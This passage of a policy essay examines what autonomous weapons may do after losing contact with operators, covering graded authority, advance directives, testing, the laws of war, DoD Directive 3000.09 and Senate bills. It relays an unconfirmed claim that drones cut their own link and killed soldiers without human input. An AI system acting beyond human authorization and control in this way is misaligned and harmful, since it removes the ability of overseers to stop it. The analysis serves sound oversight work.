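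*Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, Oktenli's research proposal to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, reports results from 350 simulated runs across seven scenarios. In these runs, 3.4% of actions were unsafe under graded authority, compared with 18.7% under Simplex switching and 42.3% under a single threshold. For its proposed physical tests, the proposal defines an unsafe action as a command that exceeds the speed or turn rate allowed at the current authority level. If the simulations used the same definition, the comparison favours graded authority, which is built around such levels. The definition also covers only how a vehicle moves, so results based on it offer little evidence about whether a weapon would attack the right target.

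The proposed tests would use a small wheeled robot, with 15 runs in each of five fault scenarios. *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed*, Oktenli's description of the robot, lists physical testing as still to be done. The software lowers the robot's authority when a trust score falls below 0.6 and raises it only when the score is above 0.8. It also allows at most two changes of level in any ten seconds, with no exception described for downgrades. If trust fell, recovered and fell again within ten seconds, the limit could block the second downgrade, when authority should drop immediately. Limiting only upgrades would be safer.

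The basic idea doesn't depend on Oktenli's results. *Human–AI Handovers* (2026), a preprint about shared decisions in high-stakes work, also uses separate thresholds and timers to stop control from switching back and forth between a person and an AI. But the right thresholds, delays and levels for a weapon won't be known until someone tests them on hardware against realistic jamming.

### Decisions made before launch

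A commander who won't be able to reach the weapon has to choose these rules in advance. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes recording the choices in an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide. A commander would similarly set out what an autonomous system may do while people can't intervene.

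A directive would describe the system and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for what. It would also require the system to keep records for later review. For lost coverage, it might contain instructions such as these:

- If the link fails before an operator has selected a target, circle for ten minutes and then return.
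- If the possible navigation error exceeds 300 metres, don't engage within a kilometre of the hospital.
- If the last clear view of the target is more than five seconds old, break off the attack.

Forces already use simpler versions of Devitt's proposal, such as an air-defence crew's weapons control status and a Reaper's emergency mission. The main difference is the preparation. The commander would work through simulated scenarios with lawyers, technical experts and experienced operators. Simulators would slow down events too fast for people to follow, such as a cyber defence system's responses, and speed up long, uneventful ones, such as an undersea patrol. The commander could then think carefully about decisions that would take milliseconds or weeks in reality.

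Devitt argues that people can be responsible for results that appear long after they act, as someone who plants a garden feels responsible for the harvest six months later. But a commander must have understood what they were approving. If developers withheld test results showing that a camera confuses buses with trucks, the commander's signature would mean much less. Devitt draws the same lesson from medicine, where misleading information can undermine the validity of a patient's directive.

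Medicine's experience with advance care directives is also a warning. Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that they have failed to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and real situations rarely match the ones people planned for. Combat is at least as unpredictable, and opponents try to create situations that nobody planned for. Devitt replies that designers can restrict a machine to a small set of functions, and that it won't change its mind about the agreement. That is a fair argument for narrow missions, such as two of her less controversial examples, a torpedo sent to disable a ship and robots searching tunnels for trapped miners. It is weaker for a weapon searching a town, where many more situations are relevant.

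A directive also goes out of date, as the stored waypoints did on the Reaper that flew away from its airfield in 2017. A directive for a weapon should therefore have an expiry time and a limited area. Once the time expires or the weapon leaves the area, only the most cautious permissions should remain.

### Testing degraded states

US test guidance addresses much of this. Oktenli writes in the first Modern War Institute essay that Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 requires operational and live-fire tests of autonomous systems to include adversarial inputs and "cognitive" electronic attack, meaning jamming that adapts to its target. The tests must also consider the new ways an attacker could exploit data, models and sensors, and explore failed and degraded states throughout the system's life. Oktenli criticizes the manual for not explicitly requiring testers to record the permission state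 over time.

Testers can't try every combination of failures. Sandia National Laboratories (2026), in work on the cyber security of nuclear reactors, calculates that there are 75,287,520 ways to choose five elements from a set of 100, which would take 143 years to test at one a minute. The order of the five failures also matters, which multiplies the number of cases by 120. For example, the Reaper's loss of data was so damaging because an attempt to send it a new emergency mission had already failed. Each failure can also be partial or brief, or produce data that looks good.

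Smaller combinations are manageable. The same 100 elements form 4,950 pairs, which a simulator could test in three and a half days at one pair a minute. Testers can then add larger combinations of failures that share a cause. For instance, a jammer could disrupt the data link, satellite navigation and the shared picture together, so that combination deserves far more attention than five unrelated breakdowns.

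A small, separate permission gate makes the switching logic easier to check. Oktenli's DARPA proposal reports that a program checked all 48,751 states of a model of his authority software against eight safety rules, which nobody could do for a large neural network. But the check covers only the switching logic, and the gate can follow all its rules and still act on a false trust score.

Simulations also include only the faults and noise that engineers thought to add. Oktenli proposes comparing the rate of unsafe actions on the physical robot with the rate in simulation, and concluding that the simulation needs fundamental revision if the physical rate is more than three times as high. Weapons developers could use a similar comparison to decide how far to trust the millions of simulated cases they can never test in flight.

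Oktenli wants testers to jam and spoof the weapon in live tests while plotting its permissions. They would check whether it loses each permission at the declared point, whether a brief break in the interference restores one too early, and whether pulsed jamming makes it repeatedly lose and regain permissions. If testers also recorded what was really in front of the weapon, they could measure how long it was free to attack something it had misidentified, and how long it was barred from stopping a real attacker.

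## Should a weapon gain freedom to act when it loses contact with people?

A commander who writes instructions for lost contact has to decide whether the weapon should then have fewer permissions, the same ones or more. Some writers favor more, arguing that a weapon with working sensors shouldn't become useless when an enemy jams its radio. Others would let the weapon only finish attacks on targets a person has already selected. Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, would ban or tightly limit target selection by machines whether or not the weapon has contact with people.

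### Judgment before launch

T. X. Hammes, a research fellow at the US National Defense University, makes the boldest case for wider autonomy in the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*. As armies jam drones, engineers make them less dependent on radio, and Hammes considers full autonomy the logical end of that contest. He also thinks it is the only practical way to use thousands of drones at once. He argues that people remain part of the decision because someone still designs, programs, positions and arms the weapon and sets the conditions for its activation, so a human "starts the loop", as with a mine. He believes the commander and the operator remain responsible for the result, and he considers it unethical to send citizens to war without the weapons to win.

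Horowitz (2025), whose office rewrote the Pentagon's policy in 2023, also places the essential human judgment before launch in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He imagines an air-to-air missile fired where communications don't work. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then finds a target with its own seeker. Nobody can overrule it, but Horowitz sees little difference from today's radar-guided missiles except that the seeker is smarter. A harder example is an uncrewed aircraft sent into a war zone with permission to attack enemy bombers. Horowitz would hold the commander who sent it accountable for every attack.

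*The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, lists what commanders would have to set in advance: boundaries, time limits, targets, prohibited actions and abort conditions. For instance, a commander might authorise attacks on armoured vehicles moving in a certain corridor but require human confirmation within 500 metres of a hospital or school. If the link fails, nobody can give that confirmation, so the requirement becomes a ban on attacks near those buildings. Such instructions can therefore reduce a weapon's freedom to act after it loses contact, as well as preserve it.

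### Finishing an attack that a person started

The middle position is that people must select the targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, quotes Paul Scharre's view that in many cases a weapon could steer itself while people "only remain in charge of authorizing targets for engagement". Under this position, a drone that loses its video link may finish its dive on a tank its operator has already marked, but it may not pick a tank itself if the operator hasn't marked one.

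Work supports part of this, since he wants weapons to be able to finish such attacks unsupervised. But his principles also allow people to activate weapons that choose their own targets, so his position is closer to Horowitz's than to a strict rule that unsupervised weapons may only finish such attacks.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission demanded it, and time-critical defences would be exempt. The group says lost communications are the strongest case for removing people from immediate decisions, but also best show the danger of doing so, because nobody can recall the weapon. Nobody can respond within the five seconds if the link is lost, so the proposal would in practice stop a weapon from attacking new targets unless a commander had already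 waived the rule.

### Limits that apply with or without a link

Human Rights Watch calls for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal only under meaningful human control. In 2021 the ICRC recommended bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. It would restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and situation, and would require human supervisors who can intervene in time. Supervisors can't intervene when a weapon has lost its link, so lost contact is a reason to stop selecting targets.

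By early 2023, more than 70 countries wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch, but a UN conference in Geneva ended in November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate one. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

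Much of the disagreement is about what a person must be able to do. For Human Rights Watch, control includes both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. Jamming leaves the commander's original judgment in place but removes the ability to act on a new one. Horowitz replies that "meaningful human control" implies a level of supervision that many existing guided weapons don't meet. That point is fair for a missile that flies for a minute but less convincing for a drone that searches for an hour. If the chance of an important change on the ground were 2% a minute, the chance of at least one such change within an hour would be about 70%.

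The two sides are closer on attacks against people. Hammes accepts that refusing to use autonomous weapons was right in the long American campaigns of drone strikes on individuals, and would still be right under those conditions. Horowitz thinks it is easier to show that a weapon can accurately attack ships or aircraft than to show that it can judge whether a person is a combatant.

### When the sensors fail too

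The argument for wider autonomy depends on the weapon still being able to do what it did in testing. Suppose an area contains five enemy tanks and 20 civilian vehicles. With a clear view, the software recognises 90% of the tanks and mistakes 2% of the civilian vehicles for tanks. If the weapon attacks everything it labels a tank, it will attack 4.5 tanks and 0.4 civilian vehicles on average, so about one attack in 12 will be on civilians. If smoke cuts recognition to 60% and raises the mistakes to 15%, the weapon will attack three tanks and three civilian vehicles on average under the same approval, so half of its attacks will be on civilians.

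Horowitz's example of the uncrewed aircraft depends on tests having shown that it can accurately attack enemy bombers. Those tests support using it in smoke, under jamming or with damaged sensors only if they covered those conditions. A commander who approved the mission based on clear-weather results hasn't made an informed judgment about what the weapon will do when it has lost some of its sensor coverage.

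Jamming that also blocks satellite navigation makes limits set in advance less reliable, because the weapon may no longer stay inside its boundary. Wider autonomy is therefore easiest to defend when only the communications link has failed, and much harder when the weapon has also lost its sensors or navigation.

None of the three camps has published a rule for every combination of failures, so the table below is an interpretation of how their arguments would apply to attacks on vehicles and equipment.

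| What has failed | Wider autonomy | Finish-only rule | Ban or tight limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link, after a person selected the target | Attack | Attack | Attack, if the person's control was meaningful |
| Link, before anyone selected a target | Search and attack within preset limits | Search and report | Search and report |
| Link and main sensors, after a person selected the target | Attack only if other sensors still identify it | Break off unless other sensors still identify it | Break off |
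| Link and main sensors, before anyone selected a target | Attack only if tests covered this condition | Don't attack | Don't attack |

A rule that expands a weapon's permissions whenever its link fails would give a force a reason to cut the link. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed claim by a Ukrainian drone developer that ten drones cut their own link near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, then found and killed Russian soldiers without human input. Basing permissions on what the commander approved and what the sensors can still establish would be safer. A commander who is willing to let a weapon select targets should authorize that explicitly before launch, and a lost link should not count as authorization.

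### Does jamming create a sanctuary?

If weapons stop attacking whenever they lose contact, an enemy can protect an area by jamming it. Under a finish-only rule, weapons that lose contact can still attack targets their operators have already selected, so the protection depends on when the link fails. Suppose a force sends 100 drones and jamming cuts off 80 of them, 50 after their operators have selected a target. Those 50 could still attack, as could the 20 with working links, for a total of 70. If the enemy moves its jammers forward so that operators have selected targets for only ten of the 80, the total falls to 30. Under wider autonomy, which would let drones select targets after losing contact, all 100 could attack in both cases.

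Oktenli replies that an enemy will attack sensors and communications whatever the rules are, and that letting a weapon keep full authority on poor evidence "simply converts uncertainty into permission". This is a good answer when jamming or smoke has degraded the weapon's sensor data, but a weaker one when only the communications link has failed, because the weapon's confidence in what it detects may then be unchanged.

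His other suggestion, a reduced but useful mode, helps in both cases. Matthew Corbett, an American intelligence officer, describes one version in a 2025 article for the Modern War Institute. When jamming cuts a reconnaissance drone off from its operator, the drone visits a list of areas loaded before launch and looks for certain enemy equipment. If it finds some, it estimates the coordinates, flies back towards its operator until the link returns, and reports them. People then decide whether to fire. Corbett notes that the components exist but that no single military drone combines them.

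Delay limits what a report-only mode can achieve. If the drone has to fly back ten kilometres at 20 metres per second to report, its information arrives more than eight minutes late. A bridge, a depot or a dug-in gun will probably still be there, but a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be over five kilometres away. Vehicles that keep moving therefore retain much of their sanctuary.

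Jamming also has drawbacks for the enemy. A transmitter that runs continuously reveals its position, so people can select it as a target, and it may disrupt the enemy's own drones. Oktenli notes that intermittent jamming is cheaper and harder to locate but leaves gaps in which operators can approve targets. Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming near the front, but the Federalist Society's *Advancements in Drone Warfare Create New Challenges* notes that they are unsuitable for deep strikes.

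*The Autonomous Battlefield* predicts that the side that waits for human approval will lose, but its main example doesn't show this. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only uncrewed systems. People controlled the machines throughout, and the brigade lost none to jamming, which the essay credits to careful planning and disciplined communications. One operation can't establish that this would work elsewhere, particularly far behind enemy lines. But it suggests that the sanctuary problem is most serious for distant, moving targets, and that forces can often reduce it without letting weapons select targets on their own.

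### The tanks that scattered

In the earlier example, a tank formation scattered in the 20 minutes before the drones arrived, which raises the question of how long an advance approval can remain valid. If the tanks averaged 30 kilometres an hour, each could be anywhere within ten kilometres of its starting point, an area of about 314 square kilometres. That is nearly twice the search area of the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which Pentagon leaders judged too risky to field.

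Work's principles don't settle the case. In his reading of US policy, once a person approves an attack on a specific group of targets, the weapon may destroy any target in the group. But after 20 minutes the weapon may be unable to tell which tanks belonged to the group. Recognising the model isn't enough, since Russia and Ukraine, for example, both use the T-72. The tanks may also have taken cover in a village that the commander never considered.

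Supporters of wider autonomy could avoid the problem by having the commander approve attacks on any enemy tank in the whole area. The approval would then still hold if the tanks scattered, but the commander would have to know much more beforehand. Work says that anyone who authorises such a weapon needs enough information about the target, the surroundings and any noncombatants present. A commander who has seen only one field would struggle to have that information for all 314 square kilometres.

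The problem is smaller if the formation stays under observation. Suppose a second drone follows the tanks until two minutes before the attack and relays their position to the swarm. The tanks could then be no more than a kilometre from there, within an area of about three square kilometres. If the swarm's own sensors followed each tank as it drove off, the drones would still be attacking vehicles the commander had approved, and even a finish-only rule could allow that.

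The approval should therefore lapse when the weapon can no longer connect a vehicle to the group the person selected, or when the vehicle leaves the area the person assessed. A commander could set limits before launch, such as one kilometre from the last confirmed position and five minutes since the last confirmed sighting. After that, the drones could search and report but not attack. Some tanks would escape, and a commander who finds that unacceptable can arrange better reconnaissance or openly approve a wider area.

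### Incoming missiles

The camps come closest to agreeing on last-ditch defence. Current US policy requires extra senior review of autonomous weapons but exempts some that defend a ship or base. Human Rights Watch, which criticises most of that policy, accepts that an exception for intercepting sudden or overwhelming attacks on a local site "may be legitimate". Americans for Responsible Innovation would exempt time-critical defences from its five-second rule.

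There are good reasons to treat these defences differently. A missile diving at a ship is already attacking, so the gun doesn't have to search a large area for something that might be a target. The crew may die if the gun waits to fire. The person in charge is usually on board and can switch the gun off without a radio link, so a jammer can't remove that control. Horowitz says a Phalanx operator turns on the automatic mode when there are too many threats to engage by hand, so a person looks at the situation shortly before the gun starts firing.

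But "defence" is too broad a category to justify machine control. The Patriot batteries and USS Gettysburg were defending something when they shot down friendly aircraft. The exception is safest for objects that fly like missiles in places where crewed aircraft don't go, and it depends on sensors that can distinguish missiles from aircraft. It also shouldn't extend to hunting launchers. Engineers developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System for the defensive purpose of finding ballistic missile launchers, but it would have searched the countryside like any other attacking weapon.

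The case for this exception is also much weaker on uncrewed ships. If a gun on an empty vessel loses contact with its operator, letting it fire at an uncertain target would protect equipment rather than a crew of 300 sailors.

### What players chose in wargames

Wargames offer some evidence of how people set permissions under pressure. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a crisis game played by 48 teams, made up of 214 people from academia, government, the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Each team advised the US president during a confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The carrier group had a new AI defence system, and according to the briefing, running it fully autonomously would raise combat effectiveness by 25 to 30%.

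Teams could recommend several rules at once. One was "auto-fire", in which the AI chose the target and fired. In another, the AI chose the target and a person fired, and in a third, people did both. Other options involved holding fire, such as not firing unless the president approved.

The researchers randomly told teams that the system assessed threats correctly 70–85% or 95–99% of the time, and that its crew had basic or extensive training. Neither difference had a statistically detectable effect on what the human teams chose. But the sample of 48 teams was too small to rule out a moderate preference for tighter control of the less accurate system. If half the teams received each description, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 40 percentage points or more. The paper also doesn't report what percentage of human teams recommended auto-fire.

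Lamparth and colleagues had three language models simulate teams in the same game. GPT-4 and GPT-4o recommended AI targeting with a human firing more often than the real teams did. GPT-3.5 recommended auto-fire about 18 percentage points more often than GPT-4o. These models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that advice on weapon permissions can change a lot between versions of a product.

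The game didn't test lost contact, because teams chose the rules while communications worked. In a better test, each team would choose two sets of rules, one for a working link and one for a dead link, and the organizers would vary whether the sensors had failed too.

Other wargames address related issues but don't answer this question. RAND's *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* included remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles, and its rules covered jamming. But participants played only two games, one of them a baseline without the new vehicles, which is too few to reveal a pattern. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a simulated Taiwan crisis in which a human team and an AI system each played the US National Security Council against the same Chinese team. It compared their crisis decisions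 and did not examine what a weapon should be allowed to do after losing its link.

Polls have a similar limitation. An Ipsos survey in 28 countries, carried out around the end of 2020 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, found that 61% of respondents opposed lethal autonomous weapons. Respondents weren't asked whether they would change their minds if jamming cut a weapon off from its operators.

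### Perimeter and the meaning of silence

The Soviet nuclear system Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", was an extreme example of delegating authority when contact is lost. It was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American attack killed the Soviet leadership. Bruce Blair, an American nuclear analyst, described it publicly in 1993. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes it in detail, drawing partly on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on it.

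Perimeter's basic hardware is well documented. The system used command rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to nuclear missiles below. In a November 1984 test, a command rocket's order launched an unarmed intercontinental missile. The system entered service in 1985. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said it was still on duty, but its current design is secret.

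Accounts differ on whether a person would have made the final decision to launch. According to Yarynich, the leadership first had to activate the system in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the General Staff was lost, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former senior officer in the missile forces, told American interviewers in 1992 that the launch would have been automatic. Hoffman reports that Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

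Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliation wouldn't have to launch on an unconfirmed warning. This resembles the sanctuary argument that an enemy gains less by cutting communications if the other side can still respond. But a mistake with nuclear weapons would do far more harm. Horowitz exempts them from his case against requiring a human in the loop, and cites the 2022 US commitment to keep one for all actions critical to presidential decisions on nuclear use.

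Even in Yarynich's account, the system required prior activation and physical evidence of an attack as well as a loss of contact, and it then passed the authority to decide to other people. Loss of contact is far less informative for a battlefield drone. *The Autonomous Battlefield* reports that Ukrainian operators routinely launch drones expecting to lose the link within minutes, so a rule that gave drones wider permissions when they lost contact would apply on most flights.

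## What do the laws of war and official policy require?

The laws of war still apply when sensors are jammed or broken. The most detailed rules on checking targets are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it, including Britain, Russia and Ukraine. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts that some of the same rules bind every state as customary law. The protocol's duties fall on people, so a commander who expects a weapon to lose coverage has to arrange beforehand for its use to remain lawful when that happens.

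### Verifying the target

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Britain and several other states take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. If a drone's camera fails but a second drone can see the target, checking with the second drone is probably feasible, but it may not be if the attack has to happen within five seconds.

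Jamming can excuse a commander for not verifying a target when verification is infeasible, but the protocol separately forbids attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective. In the earlier truck example, a minute without measurements left the truck somewhere within about 2.2 kilometres of its predicted position. A munition that dived at the predicted position would be attacking a patch of ground rather than a specific military objective, which would be unlawful however hard its operators had tried to find the truck.

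The duty also covers decisions before launch. Article 57 requires planners to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, again as far as feasible. If a commander expects heavy jamming near a town and has fibre-optic drones that can reach the target, the rule favours using them over a radio-controlled drone that will probably lose contact with its operator.

The law is less clear about what counts as one attack. If a weapon searches for an hour and strikes four vehicles, the launch could be a single attack or each strike could be a separate one. If the launch is the attack, the commander's checks beforehand have to be good enough for all four strikes. If each strike is an attack, someone has to verify each target, which nobody can do after the link is lost. The protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which doesn't settle the question. Treating the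 launch as a single attack is easier to defend for a short search of a small area than for an hour-long search over a town.

### Who has to call off an attack?

Under Article 57, an attack also "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. This provision doesn't specify who must cancel or suspend the attack, whereas the duty to verify falls explicitly on those who plan or decide on an attack.

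When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it stated that the duty to cancel an attack extends only to people with the authority and practical possibility to do so. For example, a drone loses its link, and headquarters later sees through another aircraft that a school bus has stopped beside the target. The drone strikes five minutes after that. On the British reading, nobody at headquarters has broken this rule, because nobody there could have stopped the drone. They would have broken it if they had failed to use a working backup channel.

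Critics of that reading object that a force could escape the duty by buying weapons that nobody can recall. According to the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol, the rule applies above all to those carrying out the attack. They argue that if a machine now performs that role, its designers and commanders must give it some equivalent ability to stop.

One argument for the British reading is that artillery shells are lawful even though nobody can recall them. This argument is weaker for a weapon that searches for an hour, because engineers could have given it a way to abort. Even on the British reading, the commander must account for foreseeable changes when verifying the target and choosing the weapon.

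The word "apparent" limits the duty to cancel on either reading. When a camera fails, nobody knows what is there any more, but it has not become apparent that the target is a bus. The duty therefore applies most clearly when new evidence contradicts the old, for example when a drone's last clear image shows children. The duty to verify and the rule on doubt matter more when evidence disappears.

### How much doubt is too much?

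Under Article 50 of the protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Under Article 52, an attacker in doubt must likewise presume that objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as houses and schools, are not in military use.

The second rule covers doubt about whether a school contains soldiers. It doesn't clearly cover doubt about what kind of object something is, such as whether a radar track is an airliner or a bomber. The crew that shot down flight 752 faced this kind of doubt. These presumptions also don't protect friendly forces. A crew that fires on an unidentified aircraft and hits an ally may have broken its rules of engagement without breaching either article, so that protection has to come from weapons control statuses and IFF.

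The protocol doesn't say how much doubt triggers the presumption, and states disagree:

- The Red Cross commentary says that people of doubtful status should count as civilians until more information is available.
- Britain applies the rule only to "substantial doubt" that remains after a proper assessment. It adds that the rule doesn't override a commander's duty to protect the troops under their command.
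- In the *Galić* case in 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether it was reasonable, on the information available to the attacker, to believe that the person was a combatant.
- The Pentagon's law of war manual long denied that customary law contained any such presumption. Since a revision in July 2023, it has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

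None of these four tests sets a numerical threshold. After the outage in which two vehicles' tracks may have swapped, there was a 65% chance that the first vehicle was hostile. If the remaining 35% is the chance that it was a civilian bus, the doubt would probably be too great to allow an attack under any of the tests. If the chance that it was hostile were 95%, the tests might well give different answers. The 71% firing threshold in the earlier loss model is separate from these legal tests.

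Britain's exception for protecting troops also seems weaker for uncrewed weapons. A frigate's crew may die if it waits for a better look, but a drone circling a road can usually wait, using only some extra fuel. The exception could still apply if the drone were protecting soldiers nearby.

The rule on doubt also works in practice only if someone or something registers the doubt. An operator whose screen still shows an out-of-date "hostile" label sees no reason for doubt. The tests based on reasonableness partly address this, since it isn't reasonable to rely on a display that the force knows to be misleading. They protect much less against a new kind of spoofing that nobody had reason to suspect.

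### What the Pentagon removed in 2023

The treaty rules don't mention data links, but US policy once did. The Department of Defense issued the first version of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012. It required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised person hadn't already selected. This was in effect the finish-only rule from the previous section.

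The Department of Defense's 2023 version drops the clause from the passage on semi-autonomous weapons and doesn't restate it in the duties of the armed services, the testing rules or the guidelines for senior review. A more general test replaces it. A semi-autonomous weapon can skip senior review only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A drone meant to start choosing its own targets when its link fails has such a mode. Unless it falls under another exemption, such as the one for certain defensive weapons, three senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding.

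That change may be smaller than it first appears. The 2012 clause was one of the conditions for ordinary approval, although it reads like a flat ban. Under the next paragraph, weapons that fell outside those conditions went to senior officials. On that reading, both versions let a drone choose new targets after losing its link if the required officials approve. Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that the changes were "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense. He also said that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon.

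The old clause required a design that prevented the behaviour, whereas the new test depends on what the weapon is intended to do, and this difference matters for lost coverage. A munition such as the Switchblade 600 might switch to the wrong truck after losing its link. Because nobody intended that, the weapon would still count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review. The 2023 directive covers such cases only through its general duty to make failures unlikely and limit their consequences. Its definition of failure includes degraded communications, but also says that minimising failures doesn't mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

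The 2023 text of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which people can exercise before launch. It also sets out how to get fully autonomous weapons approved. A Pentagon official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", but that phrase does not appear in the 2023 text.

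### Stop, or get an answer

Both versions contain a second rule, and this one became stricter. The 2012 version required a weapon that couldn't complete an engagement in the time its commander intended to terminate it or "seek" more input from an operator. The 2023 version also applies when the weapon can't complete the engagement within the intended geographic area or other relevant constraints, and it requires the weapon to "obtain" that input before continuing.

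The change from "seek" to "obtain" matters when the link is dead. A weapon could arguably seek input by sending a request that nobody receives, but obtaining input requires an answer, so without one the weapon has to stop.

The rule applies when the weapon can't stay within the limits its commander and operator intended, so a lost link or a failed camera doesn't trigger it by itself. Suppose a commander tells a drone to attack only inside a certain area and only before noon. If the drone loses its link but still knows its position and the time, it can carry on. If it loses satellite navigation and can no longer tell whether it is inside the area, it should stop or ask its operator. If the commander also required a clear view of the target within the last five seconds, smoke that blocked the view for longer than that would trigger the rule too. The directive leaves the choice of limits to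 the people who plan the mission.

The stop-or-ask rule also applies to semi-autonomous weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver doesn't cover the basic policy that contains the rule.

The 2023 version also added an exemption from senior review for operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against objects. If a gun on an uncrewed vessel loses its only link to an operator, nobody can supervise or stop it. The gun then seems to fall outside the exemption until the link is restored, but the directive doesn't specify what happens to its permissions.

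### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published its article on the directive's definitions. No new version appears to have been public by early December, although the Pentagon could have issued one without releasing it.

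The memorandum doesn't mention lost communications, and two of its principles can support different fallback rules. It says that military AI must be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system "and take corrective action as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has lost its link, so this principle seems to favour tight limits on what the drone may do alone. But the memorandum also says that no company or adversary should be able to prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. A weapon that stops attacking whenever an enemy jams it arguably gives the enemy that ability.

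The second principle is probably aimed mostly at suppliers. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that earlier in 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove contract terms against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Whoever rewrites the directive will still have to decide which principle applies when an enemy jams the system, and restoring the 2012 clause would be one way to settle that.

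Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent friendly fire and questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis (Gallego 2026). He also raised the possibility that an adversary could manipulate hastily fielded weapons into causing an incident so that a host country would restrict American use of its bases or airspace. If so, spoofing a weapon could benefit an enemy even if the mistaken shot had no military value.

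### Two Senate bills

Two bills from June 2026 would write rules on degraded weapons into law. The Senate referred both to its Armed Services Committee.

U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697) would revive the 2012 safeguard almost word for word and extend it from semi-autonomous weapons to autonomous ones. Any weapon that is an uncrewed platform, or part of one, would have to be designed not to select and engage new targets after communications are degraded or lost.

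The bill also covers "general classes or specific types of targets" that an operator hasn't previously selected. This wording is probably meant to stop a weapon from attacking a whole category of vehicle on its own. But the wording might let a commander select "all T-72 tanks" before launch and argue that the weapon may then hunt for them without a link. The better reading seems to be that each individual tank is still a target that nobody selected, but the bill would be clearer if it said so.

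A second provision would require weapons to give operators feedback on "the quality and sufficiency of the data inputs relied upon", in real time or close to it. That would discourage displays that show a coasting track as though it were current. The requirement wouldn't help once the link has failed, because the warning couldn't reach the operator.

The bill would also bar a weapon from widening its own range of targets or its area without explicit human authorisation. In the case of the scattered tanks, the drones would need a fresh decision by a "designated commander" before they could search more widely, which the bill defines as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. Taken literally, that could be a general far from the battlefield, who would be slow to reach and might know less about the area than the brigade's commander.

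The bill's exception for urgent defence would lift the main requirements when there is too little time for a person to authorise each interception and no death or serious injury is reasonably foreseeable. It exempts systems used only against incoming munitions, "or" uncrewed aircraft systems. This wording is presumably meant to cover defences against drones, but it seems to cover the drones themselves. The condition about foreseeable injury is also demanding, and a Patriot battery that shares its airspace with friendly aircraft might not meet it.

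U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's bill S. 4682, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, calls for fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control when a weapon is degraded, jammed, spoofed or under attack. This would suit an air-defence battery with its crew beside it, or an aircraft like Fire Scout, which operators recovered through a second control station. Manual control is impossible for a drone whose only link is jammed.

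The bill allows for this, since the requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". Those qualifications make it realistic, but they let the Pentagon conclude that manual control isn't appropriate for a given munition, and the bill doesn't specify what the weapon should do instead. The two bills would work better together, requiring manual control when a person can be reached and otherwise barring new targets.

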